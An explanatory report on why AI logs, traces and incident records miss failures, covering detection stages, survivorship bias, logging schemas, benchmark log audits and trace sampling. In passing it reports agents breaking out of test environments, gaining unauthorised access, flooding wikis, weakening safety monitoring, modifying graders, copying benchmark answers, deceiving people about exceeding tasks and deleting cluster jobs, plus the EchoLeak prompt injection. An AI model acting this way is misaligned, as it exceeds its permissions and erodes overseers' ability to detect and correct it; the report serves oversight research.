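# What AI logs leave out, and what overseers and learning systems miss as a result

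## How a failure gets from an event to a correction

A log is a record that software keeps of events in a computer system as they happen. An AI system's logs typically include what the user typed, what the model replied, the time, and the model version. People rarely see an AI system fail as it happens. They learn about the failure afterwards, from a log or a report that draws on one, and they can only correct failures they learn about. Developers also train new AI systems on some of these records, so a failure that was never recorded is also missing from the training data.

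### The records and the people who use them

A logging schema specifies which events a system records, which fields each record includes, and how long the records are kept. Engineers usually write it before anything has gone wrong, so they have to guess what someone will later want to know.

That guess is harder for AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, browsing the web or making a purchase. A trace is the linked record of the steps in one run, and a transcript is the run's readable text, including any reasoning the model wrote out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component by default. These include the prompts and replies, the web pages the model read, and the data passing through the ordinary code that connects the model to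 its tools.

An incident database is much further from the event. It collects short accounts of failures across many companies and systems, most drawn from news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its definition of an AI incident requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". One entry in the database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), summarises three break-ins by an AI company's models in two AI-generated sentences.

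Engineers read traces to find out why a run went wrong. Safety teams search transcripts, often with automated monitors, for behaviour that nobody has complained about. Regulators mostly receive incident reports and have to ask for the logs behind them. Training pipelines, the software that turns data into the next model, can take in users' reactions to earlier answers, so a gap in the record can do damage even if no person reads it. For example, a log of approval records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was true. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, including one meant to make better use of user feedback.

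### Five stages

Suppose an agent that handles refunds pays the wrong customer. For anyone to correct the agent, the log must show the payment and the account it went to, and must still exist when someone looks. A person or a monitor must then pick this run out of thousands and recognise the payment as wrong. The company must also count the event as an incident, which depends on its reporting threshold, the rule for which events staff must or may report. If the customer sent the money back, the event may fall below that threshold. Finally, the report must reach someone who can change the agent, not just the clerk who reverses the payment.

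Each stage has its own probability for a given type of failure, measured among the failures that got through the stages before it. The chance that a failure of type k gets all the way is the product of the five:

rₖ = P(captured) × P(retained) × P(found) × P(counted) × P(passed on)

If fₖ is the true number of failures of type k, then about fₖrₖ of them become known, and the type's share of all known failures is

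fₖrₖ ÷ (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ + …)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the refund agent fails 1,000 times. In 100 cases (type A), it crashes with an error message, and r is 0.5. In the other 900 (type B), it pays the wrong person without an error message.

| Stage | Chance that a type B failure gets through | Type B failures left, of 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captured | 0.5 | 450 |
| Retained | 0.5 | 225 |
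| Found | 0.2 | 45 |
| Counted as an incident | 0.4 | 18 |
| Passed to someone who can act | 0.5 | 9 |

For type B, r is 0.01. The people in charge of repairs hear of 50 crashes and 9 wrong payments. Wrong payments are 90% of all failures but only 15% of the known ones, so an engineer who ranked repairs by the records would start with the crashes.

None of the five chances for type B is extremely low on its own; the lowest is one in five. Because they multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of known type B failures, but the weakest stage has the most room for improvement. A perfect search would raise the chance of finding a failure from 0.2 to 1 and bring the known wrong payments to 45, nearly half of the new total. Recorded wrong payments would then rise fivefold even though the agent behaved exactly as before, so a company that reports more incidents than its rivals after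 adding monitoring may not have a worse agent.

The distortion in this example is selection bias, an error that arises because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones. Missing records alone do not cause it. If both types had r = 0.01, the records would hold about one crash and nine wrong payments. Some 990 failures would be missing, but the proportions would still be right.

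Real failures don't always follow a single chain. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks, so the failure had reached at least the third stage inside the company. OpenAI did not disclose it, and explained that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared" before, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

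Outsiders learned of it separately, when independent researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more sites turned up once people were looking, including a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where the agents' queries had landed in a log that anyone could open. Each site had its own logging schema and readers, and so its own r. The last stage also looks less simple here than in the formula, because "someone who can act" may be several people. Other AI companies and website owners could not act on what only OpenAI's staff knew.

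### Wald's bombers

The best-known study of incomplete records is about aircraft. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) shows how to estimate the damage that brings a plane down when only the planes that returned can be inspected. The mathematician Abraham Wald wrote it as eight memoranda during the Second World War, when he belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them decades later.

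Wald assumed that the military knew how many planes went into combat and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Write a₀, a₁, a₂ for those returning groups as fractions of all the planes in combat, and let q be the chance of surviving a hit, which in the simplest version is the same for every hit. A plane then survives two hits with probability q². So if a fraction a₂ came home with two hits, a fraction a₂/q² must have taken two hits in the first place. Adding up over every number of hits has to give all the planes that took any:

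a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

In Wald's first example, 400 planes go out. Of these, 320 return untouched, 60 return with one to five hits, and 20 do not return. The equation gives q ≈ 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. This estimate doesn't require examining any wrecks, but it does depend on assumptions. One, as Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, is that enemy fire and not mechanical failure accounts for the missing planes.

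A later memorandum divides the plane into parts. In another hypothetical mission of 400 planes, 359 return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area but have only 19.3% of the hits, while the fuselage has 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the hits. If fire lands in proportion to area, the missing engine hits are on the planes that went down. To find the chance of surviving a hit on a given part, Wald multiplies the overall chance of surviving a hit by the part's share of hits divided by its share of area. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 0.193 ÷ 0.269, or 0.61. A hit on an engine therefore downs the plane 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5%, so putting armour where the returning planes had the most holes would have protected the wrong part.

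This is survivorship bias, a selection bias that arises when only cases that passed some test, here flying home, remain to be studied.

Casselman found very little evidence for the popular story that Wald talked a room of officers out of armouring the fuselage. There is some evidence for the background, since W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2020). Wald remarked in the last memorandum that such results can guide where to place armour, so Casselman goes slightly too far in saying that Wald offered no view on what the military should do. Analysts later applied Wald's methods to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

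If every hole on the returning planes is in one of two areas, the enemy may never hit the other area, or a hit there may always be fatal. Wald's memoranda also show that we cannot tell which from the returning planes alone. We need other information, such as the known spread of the guns or the results of a trial with dummy bullets. The refund agent presents the same problem. If we know of nine wrong payments, there could be nine in total with perfect reporting, or 900 with r = 0.01.

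Wald knew how many planes went out and how many failed to return, while overseers of AI often don't have both counts. The number of planes that went out is a denominator, meaning the number of runs, miles or uses in which a failure could have occurred. A company may know how many times its agent ran, but it can't count unnoticed failures as Wald could count missing planes, because a run that ended in an unnoticed mistake looks much like a run that went well.

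The worst-damaged bombers never returned to be examined. With AI systems, the bias may run the other way, since a spectacular failure has a fair chance of being noticed. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the more consequential failures are often hard to notice because they are plausible enough to pass for ordinary operation and are spread over several components or sessions. The paper presents this as a perspective and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

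### Missing fields, missing records and unread records

A missing field is a gap in a record that exists. Wald's last memorandum contains an example, again with hypothetical data. Hits on the engine area are fatal 18% of the time overall, but the rate is 53% for 20-millimetre cannon shells and 12% for anti-aircraft fire from the ground. If the damage record listed only the part of the plane that was hit, analysts would not know that the cannon was much more dangerous.

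Missing information also limits what outsiders can learn from EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues write that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would explain why the assistant complied. Investigators would need the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

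When a record is missing altogether, either nobody wrote it or somebody deleted it. For instance, some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores none of their data by default. Changing the schema or retention period helps only with future failures, unless another party kept a copy, as with the wiki.

An unread record is complete and available, but nobody has looked at it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the OECD entry, this happened between April and July 2026. Anthropic already held the transcripts that showed the incidents, but it searched them only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

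Fortune (2026) reported in July that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. This is the right denominator for calculating the incident rate, which is about one per 47,000 runs. That rate is a minimum because it counts only the incidents that the reviewers found.

### Why no recorded failures does not mean no failures

An empty record can come from a system that doesn't fail, from one that hardly ran, or from a chain with a very low r. An overseer can work out how much reassurance the record gives if r is known and failures reach the record independently of one another. With r = 0.01, a system could fail 100 times and still have a 37% chance of showing no known failures. It would take about 300 failures for the chance of an empty record to fall below 5%. With r = 0.5, it would take only five. The record looks the same in both cases, so an overseer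 can't tell from it which r applies.

The value of r also changes over time. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people gradually stop checking a system that is right often enough, so the chance of finding an error falls while confidence grows. One indicator they propose is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, which would measure the finding stage directly.

The hardest failures to rule out are those that damage the record itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). It includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In none of the listed cases did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. That is a fair inference for the listed cases, but an agent that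 had successfully erased its evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list. The absence of such cases could mean either that they haven't happened or that they haven't been detected.

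## What an agent trace contains and what each missing field hides

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a $300 refund on a cancelled flight. The agent sends the payment twice, then tells the customer the refund has gone through. The message is true and the customer has no reason to complain, but the airline has lost $300. Working out what happened depends on capture, the first of the five stages, and therefore on which fields the logging schema includes.

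The example is hypothetical, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The paper sorts an agent's log into inputs (everything the agent has before it acts), execution (the loop of steps it then runs) and outputs (its final submission and the grading of that submission). This scheme is designed for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but it also fits an agent doing real work if one adds the agent's effect on the outside world.

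### One run, step by step

The inputs to the refund run include the customer's request, the airline's refund policy and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer gives the model in every conversation. They also include the configuration of the scaffold, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools and decides when to stop. The airline, the scaffold's developer and the model's provider may each add instructions, so it is possible that no single party has all the inputs. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard. To rerun the incident, an investigator also needs the exact model and system version and settings such as the random seed, which Ezell and colleagues propose including in every incident report.

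Execution starts when the model produces its first output. This often contains reasoning text and usually leads to a tool call, a request for the scaffold to run a particular program. A call to the refund tool has arguments, such as the booking number and the amount, and returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error. The result becomes part of the model's context, all the text available to the model at the next step. Because the context keeps changing, an investigator can't tell from the opening prompt alone what text the model had when it made the second payment.

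Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that text planted by an attacker may be in the context only briefly and leave nothing behind. They recommend storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter. They also recommend recording everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory (the notes it keeps between sessions) so that investigators can detect tampering.

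An agent's reasoning text often shows its intention before any action does. It can also mislead, because a model's written reasons don't always match the process that produced its action.

An agent may make a tool call through an employee's account, with that employee's permissions, or under its own identity, with different permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues propose logging the identity behind each call and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. They also distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. For instance, an airline may require an employee to approve every refund over $200, but the employee may have switched on automatic approval.

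Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, each with its own context, tools and permissions. If one sub-agent handles cancellations and another handles complaints, both may pay the same refund while following their instructions. An investigator who looked at only one of them would find nothing wrong, and would need the messages between them to see that neither knew what the other had done.

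The outputs are the final answer and the reason the run stopped, such as a time limit or the agent's decision that it had finished. In a test, they also include the grader's verdict. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing what the grader received and the rules it applied, because an inconsistent AI judge or a rigid matching rule can mark a correct run as a failure.

A trace records what the agent requested and what the tool replied, but not the payment itself, and the reply may be wrong or missing. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For the refund, the relevant state is the payment service's ledger. Logs from agents that operate a web browser can also have what Pustozerova and colleagues call a semantic gap. Such a log may record a click at a certain position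 on a page when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve".

### Three records of the same refund

The thinnest record covers only the outcome. It contains the type of request, the word "resolved" and the final message, and an investigator who reads it will conclude that the run went well. A better outcome record, with figures taken from the airline's accounts, would show a payment of $600 when $300 was owed. The investigator would then know that something had gone wrong, but not where.

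A tool-call record with only names and times would show two calls to the refund tool a few seconds apart. That might be a fault, or the booking might have had two passengers. The arguments show that the second call was a duplicate, because both calls give the same passenger, booking and amount. Suppose the results also show that the first call timed out and the second returned a confirmation. The payment service may still have paid the first refund before the connection dropped, so the investigator would have to check its ledger.

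The tool-call record still doesn't show why there was a second call, and the right repair depends on the reason. If the scaffold repeated the request automatically, the model's output contains one refund call and the scaffold's log contains two. The airline should then fix the retry code, because retraining the model wouldn't help. If the model made the second call, its context at the time shows whether the timeout message was still there or the scaffold had trimmed it to save space, and the conversation shows whether the customer had insisted that no money had arrived. With a full trace, an investigator can tell which of these happened.

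Each missing field conceals different failures. The table gives one example for each; most are hypothetical.

| Missing field | A failure that the gap can conceal |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt and policy | An instruction to "retry until confirmed" caused the second payment |
| Model and scaffold version | Double refunds began with last week's software update |
| Context at each step | The scaffold had trimmed the first confirmation before the model acted again |
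| Reasoning text | The agent considered underperforming on a test, then answered honestly |
| Tool arguments | Both refunds went to the same passenger |
| Tool results | The tool returned an error and the agent reported success |
| Identity and permissions | The agent used an employee's account to exceed its own refund limit |
| Approvals actually given | The policy required a person's approval and nobody gave it |
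| Memory reads and writes | An attacker planted a false instruction in an earlier session |
| Messages between sub-agents | Two sub-agents each paid the same refund |
| Grader's input and decision | A software error marked a correct cancellation as wrong |
| State of the outside system | The first payment went through despite the timeout |

A trace can contain every step and still not reveal the fault. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted results and misdirected messages, into five multi-agent applications. They collected 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones, removed the signs of their own interference, and asked five language models to name the fault in each trace.

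One kind of injected fault made a guardrail, an automatic check that should have blocked a request, record "pass" instead. Each model listed this fault among its top three guesses in at most one of 25 cases. The forged approval looks exactly like a real one, and giving the models a normal run for comparison didn't help. To recognise it, a reader has to know from another source that the policy forbade the request.

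DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model in the study, included repeated tool calls in its top three guesses for only 2 of the 25 runs in which an agent made an identical call at least three times. This fault should have been easier to identify, because the trace shows the repetition. The best result was 12 of 25, from a much smaller model. Across all ten kinds of fault, DeepSeek-v4-pro's first guess was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

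### What current schemas include

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs so that tools from different companies can read them. Its traces consist of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a model call, and links it to the operation that triggered it. The project's conventions for generative AI classify each field as required, required under certain conditions, recommended or opt-in.

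The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires only one field for a tool call, the operation's name, which is normally "execute_tool" whatever the tool does. It also requires an error type if the call failed, and recommends the tool's name. The arguments and result are opt-in. For the agent as a whole, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the operation and the model's provider, and recommends details such as the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed. The system prompt, input and output messages, and tool definitions are opt-in.

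An airline that kept these defaults would record two refund calls, their durations and perhaps a timeout. Its investigators couldn't tell from this whether the second payment was a duplicate or a refund for another passenger.

OpenTelemetry's reasons for leaving the content out are that prompts and outputs are sensitive and often large, so storing them can be expensive, can conflict with privacy regulation, and may call for stricter access rules than ordinary operational data. The full traces that Zhang and colleagues collected had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, and the longest had about 638,000. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. That could preserve the messages and arguments the refund investigation needs, but a developer has to choose this option and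 set it up, and the conventions don't show how many do.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are also unfinished. Its *Moved* notice points to a separate repository, and the software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the conventions there were still marked "Development", with no official release, on August 21, 2026. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, which gives the grader's decision a place in the trace, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of each tool span's title. An earlier revision stopped recording every message as a separate event because engineers found the many small events in long conversations painful to search.

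*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging system that captures more by default, across three "surfaces". The operational surface contains calls to the agent's own functions and their timing. The cognitive surface contains prompts, replies and any reasoning text the model exposes. The contextual surface contains the agent's traffic with databases, files and web services. All entries share trace identifiers, so an investigator can match a piece of reasoning to the database query that followed it.

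However, the algorithm that AlSayyad and colleagues publish stores only a summary of each function's arguments and result. The paper gives the number of arguments and the type of the result as examples of what the summary contains, and neither would show that two refunds had the same booking number. The paper reports no test of how much the three surfaces help an investigator.

Two groups of researchers have instead started from what an investigator would need to know. Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information, grouped into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and match each kind to the causes it could help identify. They also separate what belongs in an incident report, such as a redacted log, from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The second category includes whether the agent got access to a tool through the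 user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. Even detailed logs can miss such facts. Snapshots of an agent's browser, for example, may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list 17 elements for security incidents. Several elements pair what the design allowed with what happened: tools available and tools used, planned and actual autonomy, planned and actual arrangement of sub-agents. They draw a comparison with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The list also includes the authentication tokens the agent used. These help trace who did what, but a log containing working credentials would give attackers a reason to steal it. Both lists are based on argument and expert judgement, and neither group compares investigations with and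 without the extra fields.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | AgentTrace | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and messages | Opt-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | No separate field | Where the model exposes it | Yes | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Identity and permissions | No | No | How the agent got access | Identity, delegation chain, tokens |
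| Outside systems | No | Calls to them | State before, during and after | Data written, actions on the operating system |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging. Most approaches keep inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that software can observe a call and its duration directly, while someone has to deliberately attach the reason or permission to the action.

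They also find that most approaches collect data from inside the agent's own software, and only a few combine this with recording at the boundary, where requests leave for outside services. Using both would help in the refund case. If the scaffold had repeated the first payment request without reporting it to the model, a recorder at the boundary would still capture both requests, and a recorder inside would show that the model had made only one.

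The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't specify any fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

### Failures that test scores did not show

The best evidence that missing fields matter comes from benchmarks, where researchers can compare a score with the log behind it. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public agent logs, grouped the problems they found, and checked the groups against reports from organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. They ended up with 15 kinds of problem in three classes.

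An agent's score can misstate what the agent can do. Web agents have inflated their scores by finding a benchmark's dataset online and copying the answers, and coding agents have done so by looking up a future version of the code they were supposed to fix. Scores can also be too low. In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug in one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

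Another class covers scores that are accurate but predict performance in real use poorly, for example because pop-ups stop web agents whatever their other abilities. The last class covers safety. A coding agent scores zero whether it fails through a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the code. The excessive refunds also belong in this class.

This taxonomy shows that such problems exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Not every item in it required a record of the agent's steps. For example, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, and a reviewer can judge the quality of finished code without knowing how the agent wrote it.

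For their own experiment, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, a 50-task customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent has to talk with the customer, look up and change database entries, and follow a policy document. The researchers examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

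The usual score is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% per attempt, pass^5 falls to 33%. The measure is deliberately strict, since an airline needs an agent that handles refunds correctly every time. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and succeeds in cᵢ of them, the estimate over T tasks is

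pass^k = (1/T) × Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) ÷ C(nᵢ, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it is 126 ÷ 252, or 0.5, because the one failed attempt belongs to half of the possible groups.

The researchers first searched the logs for tasks that fewer than 5% of attempts solved and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They then gave two AI judges the full prompt, the agent's log, its submission and the answer key, and asked whether the submission deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

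The paper reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy gave no grounds to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original score was 48% below the corrected one, and the paper therefore describes performance as "under-elicited by nearly 50%", meaning that the benchmark had shown only about half of the reliability the agents were capable of.

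These averages imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%, so hardly any agent could pass them consistently. But the search was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them, because it started from tasks with very low success rates and the judges were instructed to set aside any run that had passed. It could have missed overly generous grading, so the true correction may be somewhat smaller.

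The specific faults are still convincing, because anyone can check them by comparing the answer key with the policy. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the researchers' own list. The judges were less exact. GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks on that list, but only 66% of the tasks it flagged were on it.

This work needed all three parts of the log. From the tool calls alone, a reader could see that an agent had refused to cancel a ticket. The reader would also need the policy to know that the refusal was right, and the answer key to know why the benchmark had marked it wrong.

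A further test compared unsafe behaviour in agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. An AI judge read the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

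One objection is that better benchmarks would make all this unnecessary. The τ-Bench result partly supports it. All 25 faults were in the benchmark, not the agents, so its maintainers can correct them once, and a careful reader could have found the nine policy conflicts before running any agent. Another benchmark could test resistance to persuasion directly. Kirgis and colleagues accept the point in theory, but argue that as tasks grow longer and success becomes harder to define, even rigorous designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will discover. Agents have already modified the code that graded them, and designers can close such a loophole only after someone notices it.

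They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the benchmark's quality. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as an agent that never considered it. Checking the answer can't distinguish the two, but reading their reasoning text might.

The objection is stronger for the double refund, because a benchmark could catch it by checking the ledger after every run. But the developer would still need the trace to tell whether the retry code was faulty or the model gave in to a customer. And once the agent deals with real customers, the developer has no answer key for which refunds were due.

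## Records that are switched off, sampled out or deleted

The airline could adopt every field in these schemas and still have no record of its double refund. An engineer might have turned logging off in that part of the system. The software might have kept only one run in a hundred and discarded this one. Or it might have deleted the record on schedule before the accounts department noticed that $300 was missing.

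### Eleven months without a flag

Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that read a conversation, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A classifier can block a reply and log a flag so that someone reviews the conversation. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the safeguards covered none of the traffic on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

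The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that the cause was one setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

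Anthropic could check all this afterwards, though too late to block anything, because it still had the raw transcripts. A flag is a judgement about a text, so another model can repeat the judgement if the text is kept, and a newer model may do it better. A company that kept the flags but deleted the conversations could never find out whether the flags were right.

For the check, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either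 legitimate or harmful research. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is good for the 62 and weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic says in a footnote to its report that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. The attacker's transcripts would be among the 378, of which staff read a random 30. Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible with problems in up to about a tenth of the 378 (the calculation is below). The result also depends on Sonnet 5's recall, the share of dangerous conversations that it marks. If its recall were 50%, it would have missed as many as it found.

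Someone could perhaps have noticed the gap sooner. Red-teamers were sending dangerous requests through these platforms, so working classifiers should have logged hundreds of flags. But a log that contains only flags looks the same when the classifier is off as when nobody asks anything dangerous. If the classifier had been set up to log each conversation it checked as well, a count of zero checks would have been a clear sign that it was off.

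Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, with the gap still open. That report hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk at all, and it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low". The company now says that the February rating should have been "low". (The August report also moved the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

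Anthropic also writes that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right thing to worry about and quotes another case from the same Anthropic document. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured and removed nothing, and nobody noticed for several model generations.

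All of these figures are Anthropic's own. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different part of the document and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it.

### When no other copy exists

A second incident in the Risk Report shows how much the surviving transcripts mattered. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many jobs running on the cluster.

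The incident was discovered only because of the deletions, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake and meant to delete only its own jobs. That may well be true, but the company acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If the sub-agent had done something less conspicuous, such as copying a file, it might have gone unnoticed.

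People caused both of these gaps by accident, but agents can cause such gaps too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

Customers of an AI product, unlike its maker, can't inspect the software that writes their logs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can open a company's files on an employee's behalf, is supposed to record each access in the company's audit log. Security teams use these records to find out who has seen a confidential document, for instance after an employee leaves for a competitor. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the log showing any access to it.

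Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 but told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers. Customers learned of it from Korman's article, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. According to Korman, another researcher had described the problem a year earlier, and the gap could also arise by chance in ordinary use. A company could therefore have incomplete logs without anyone trying to hide anything.

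Microsoft's reasoning was that the fix reached customers automatically and they had nothing to install. That is fair for future log entries, but the fix did not correct the old ones. A company that had already used the old logs to conclude that nobody opened a certain file had good reason to check again. To do so, it would have needed to know about the problem and to have another record, such as the stored text of employees' conversations with Copilot.

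### Sampling before and after a run

Full traces are large, and many operators keep only a sample of them. OpenTelemetry's documentation distinguishes head sampling, in which the software decides at the start of a run whether to record it, from tail sampling, in which it decides after seeing all or most of the run.

Head sampling saves storage because the software decides at the start of a run whether to record it, and never has to store the runs it skips. However, that decision can't take into account anything that happens during the run. The software often computes the decision from the run's identifier, so that every component makes the same choice. This consistency matters when several agents share a task. If two sub-agents each paid the same refund and each one's software independently kept 10% of its records, the logs would show both payments only 1% of the time.

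With tail sampling, the software holds each trace until the run is over, then applies rules to decide whether to keep it. It might keep every run that had an error, every run that took unusually long, and 1% of the rest. Holding all the unfinished runs can take a lot of memory when agents work for hours. The rules also depend on the signals in the trace. A rule that keeps errors would save the trace if the first refund call timed out, but if both calls returned a confirmation, the run would look normal and the software would probably discard its trace.

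For the refund agent in the earlier example, head sampling at 1% would keep about 1% of both crashes and wrong payments, so their proportions would stay about right. Tail sampling by the rules above would keep all 100 crashes but only about nine of the 900 wrong payments. Wrong payments would then make up about 8% of the recorded failures, although they were 90% of all failures.

This bias is easier to correct than most if the operator records the sampling rates. Each wrong payment in the sample represents 100 runs, so nine imply about 900 wrong payments. The estimate is rough because the sample could easily have contained six or twelve by chance. It also depends on someone recognising the nine as failures.

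Rare failures are where sampling does the most damage. Suppose that an agent fails in 1 of every 100,000 runs, that it makes a million runs, and that the operator keeps a random 1% of them. We expect ten failures, of which a tenth of one ends up in the sample. For failure rate p, sampling rate s and N runs, the chance of keeping at least one example is

1 − (1 − ps)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Nps)

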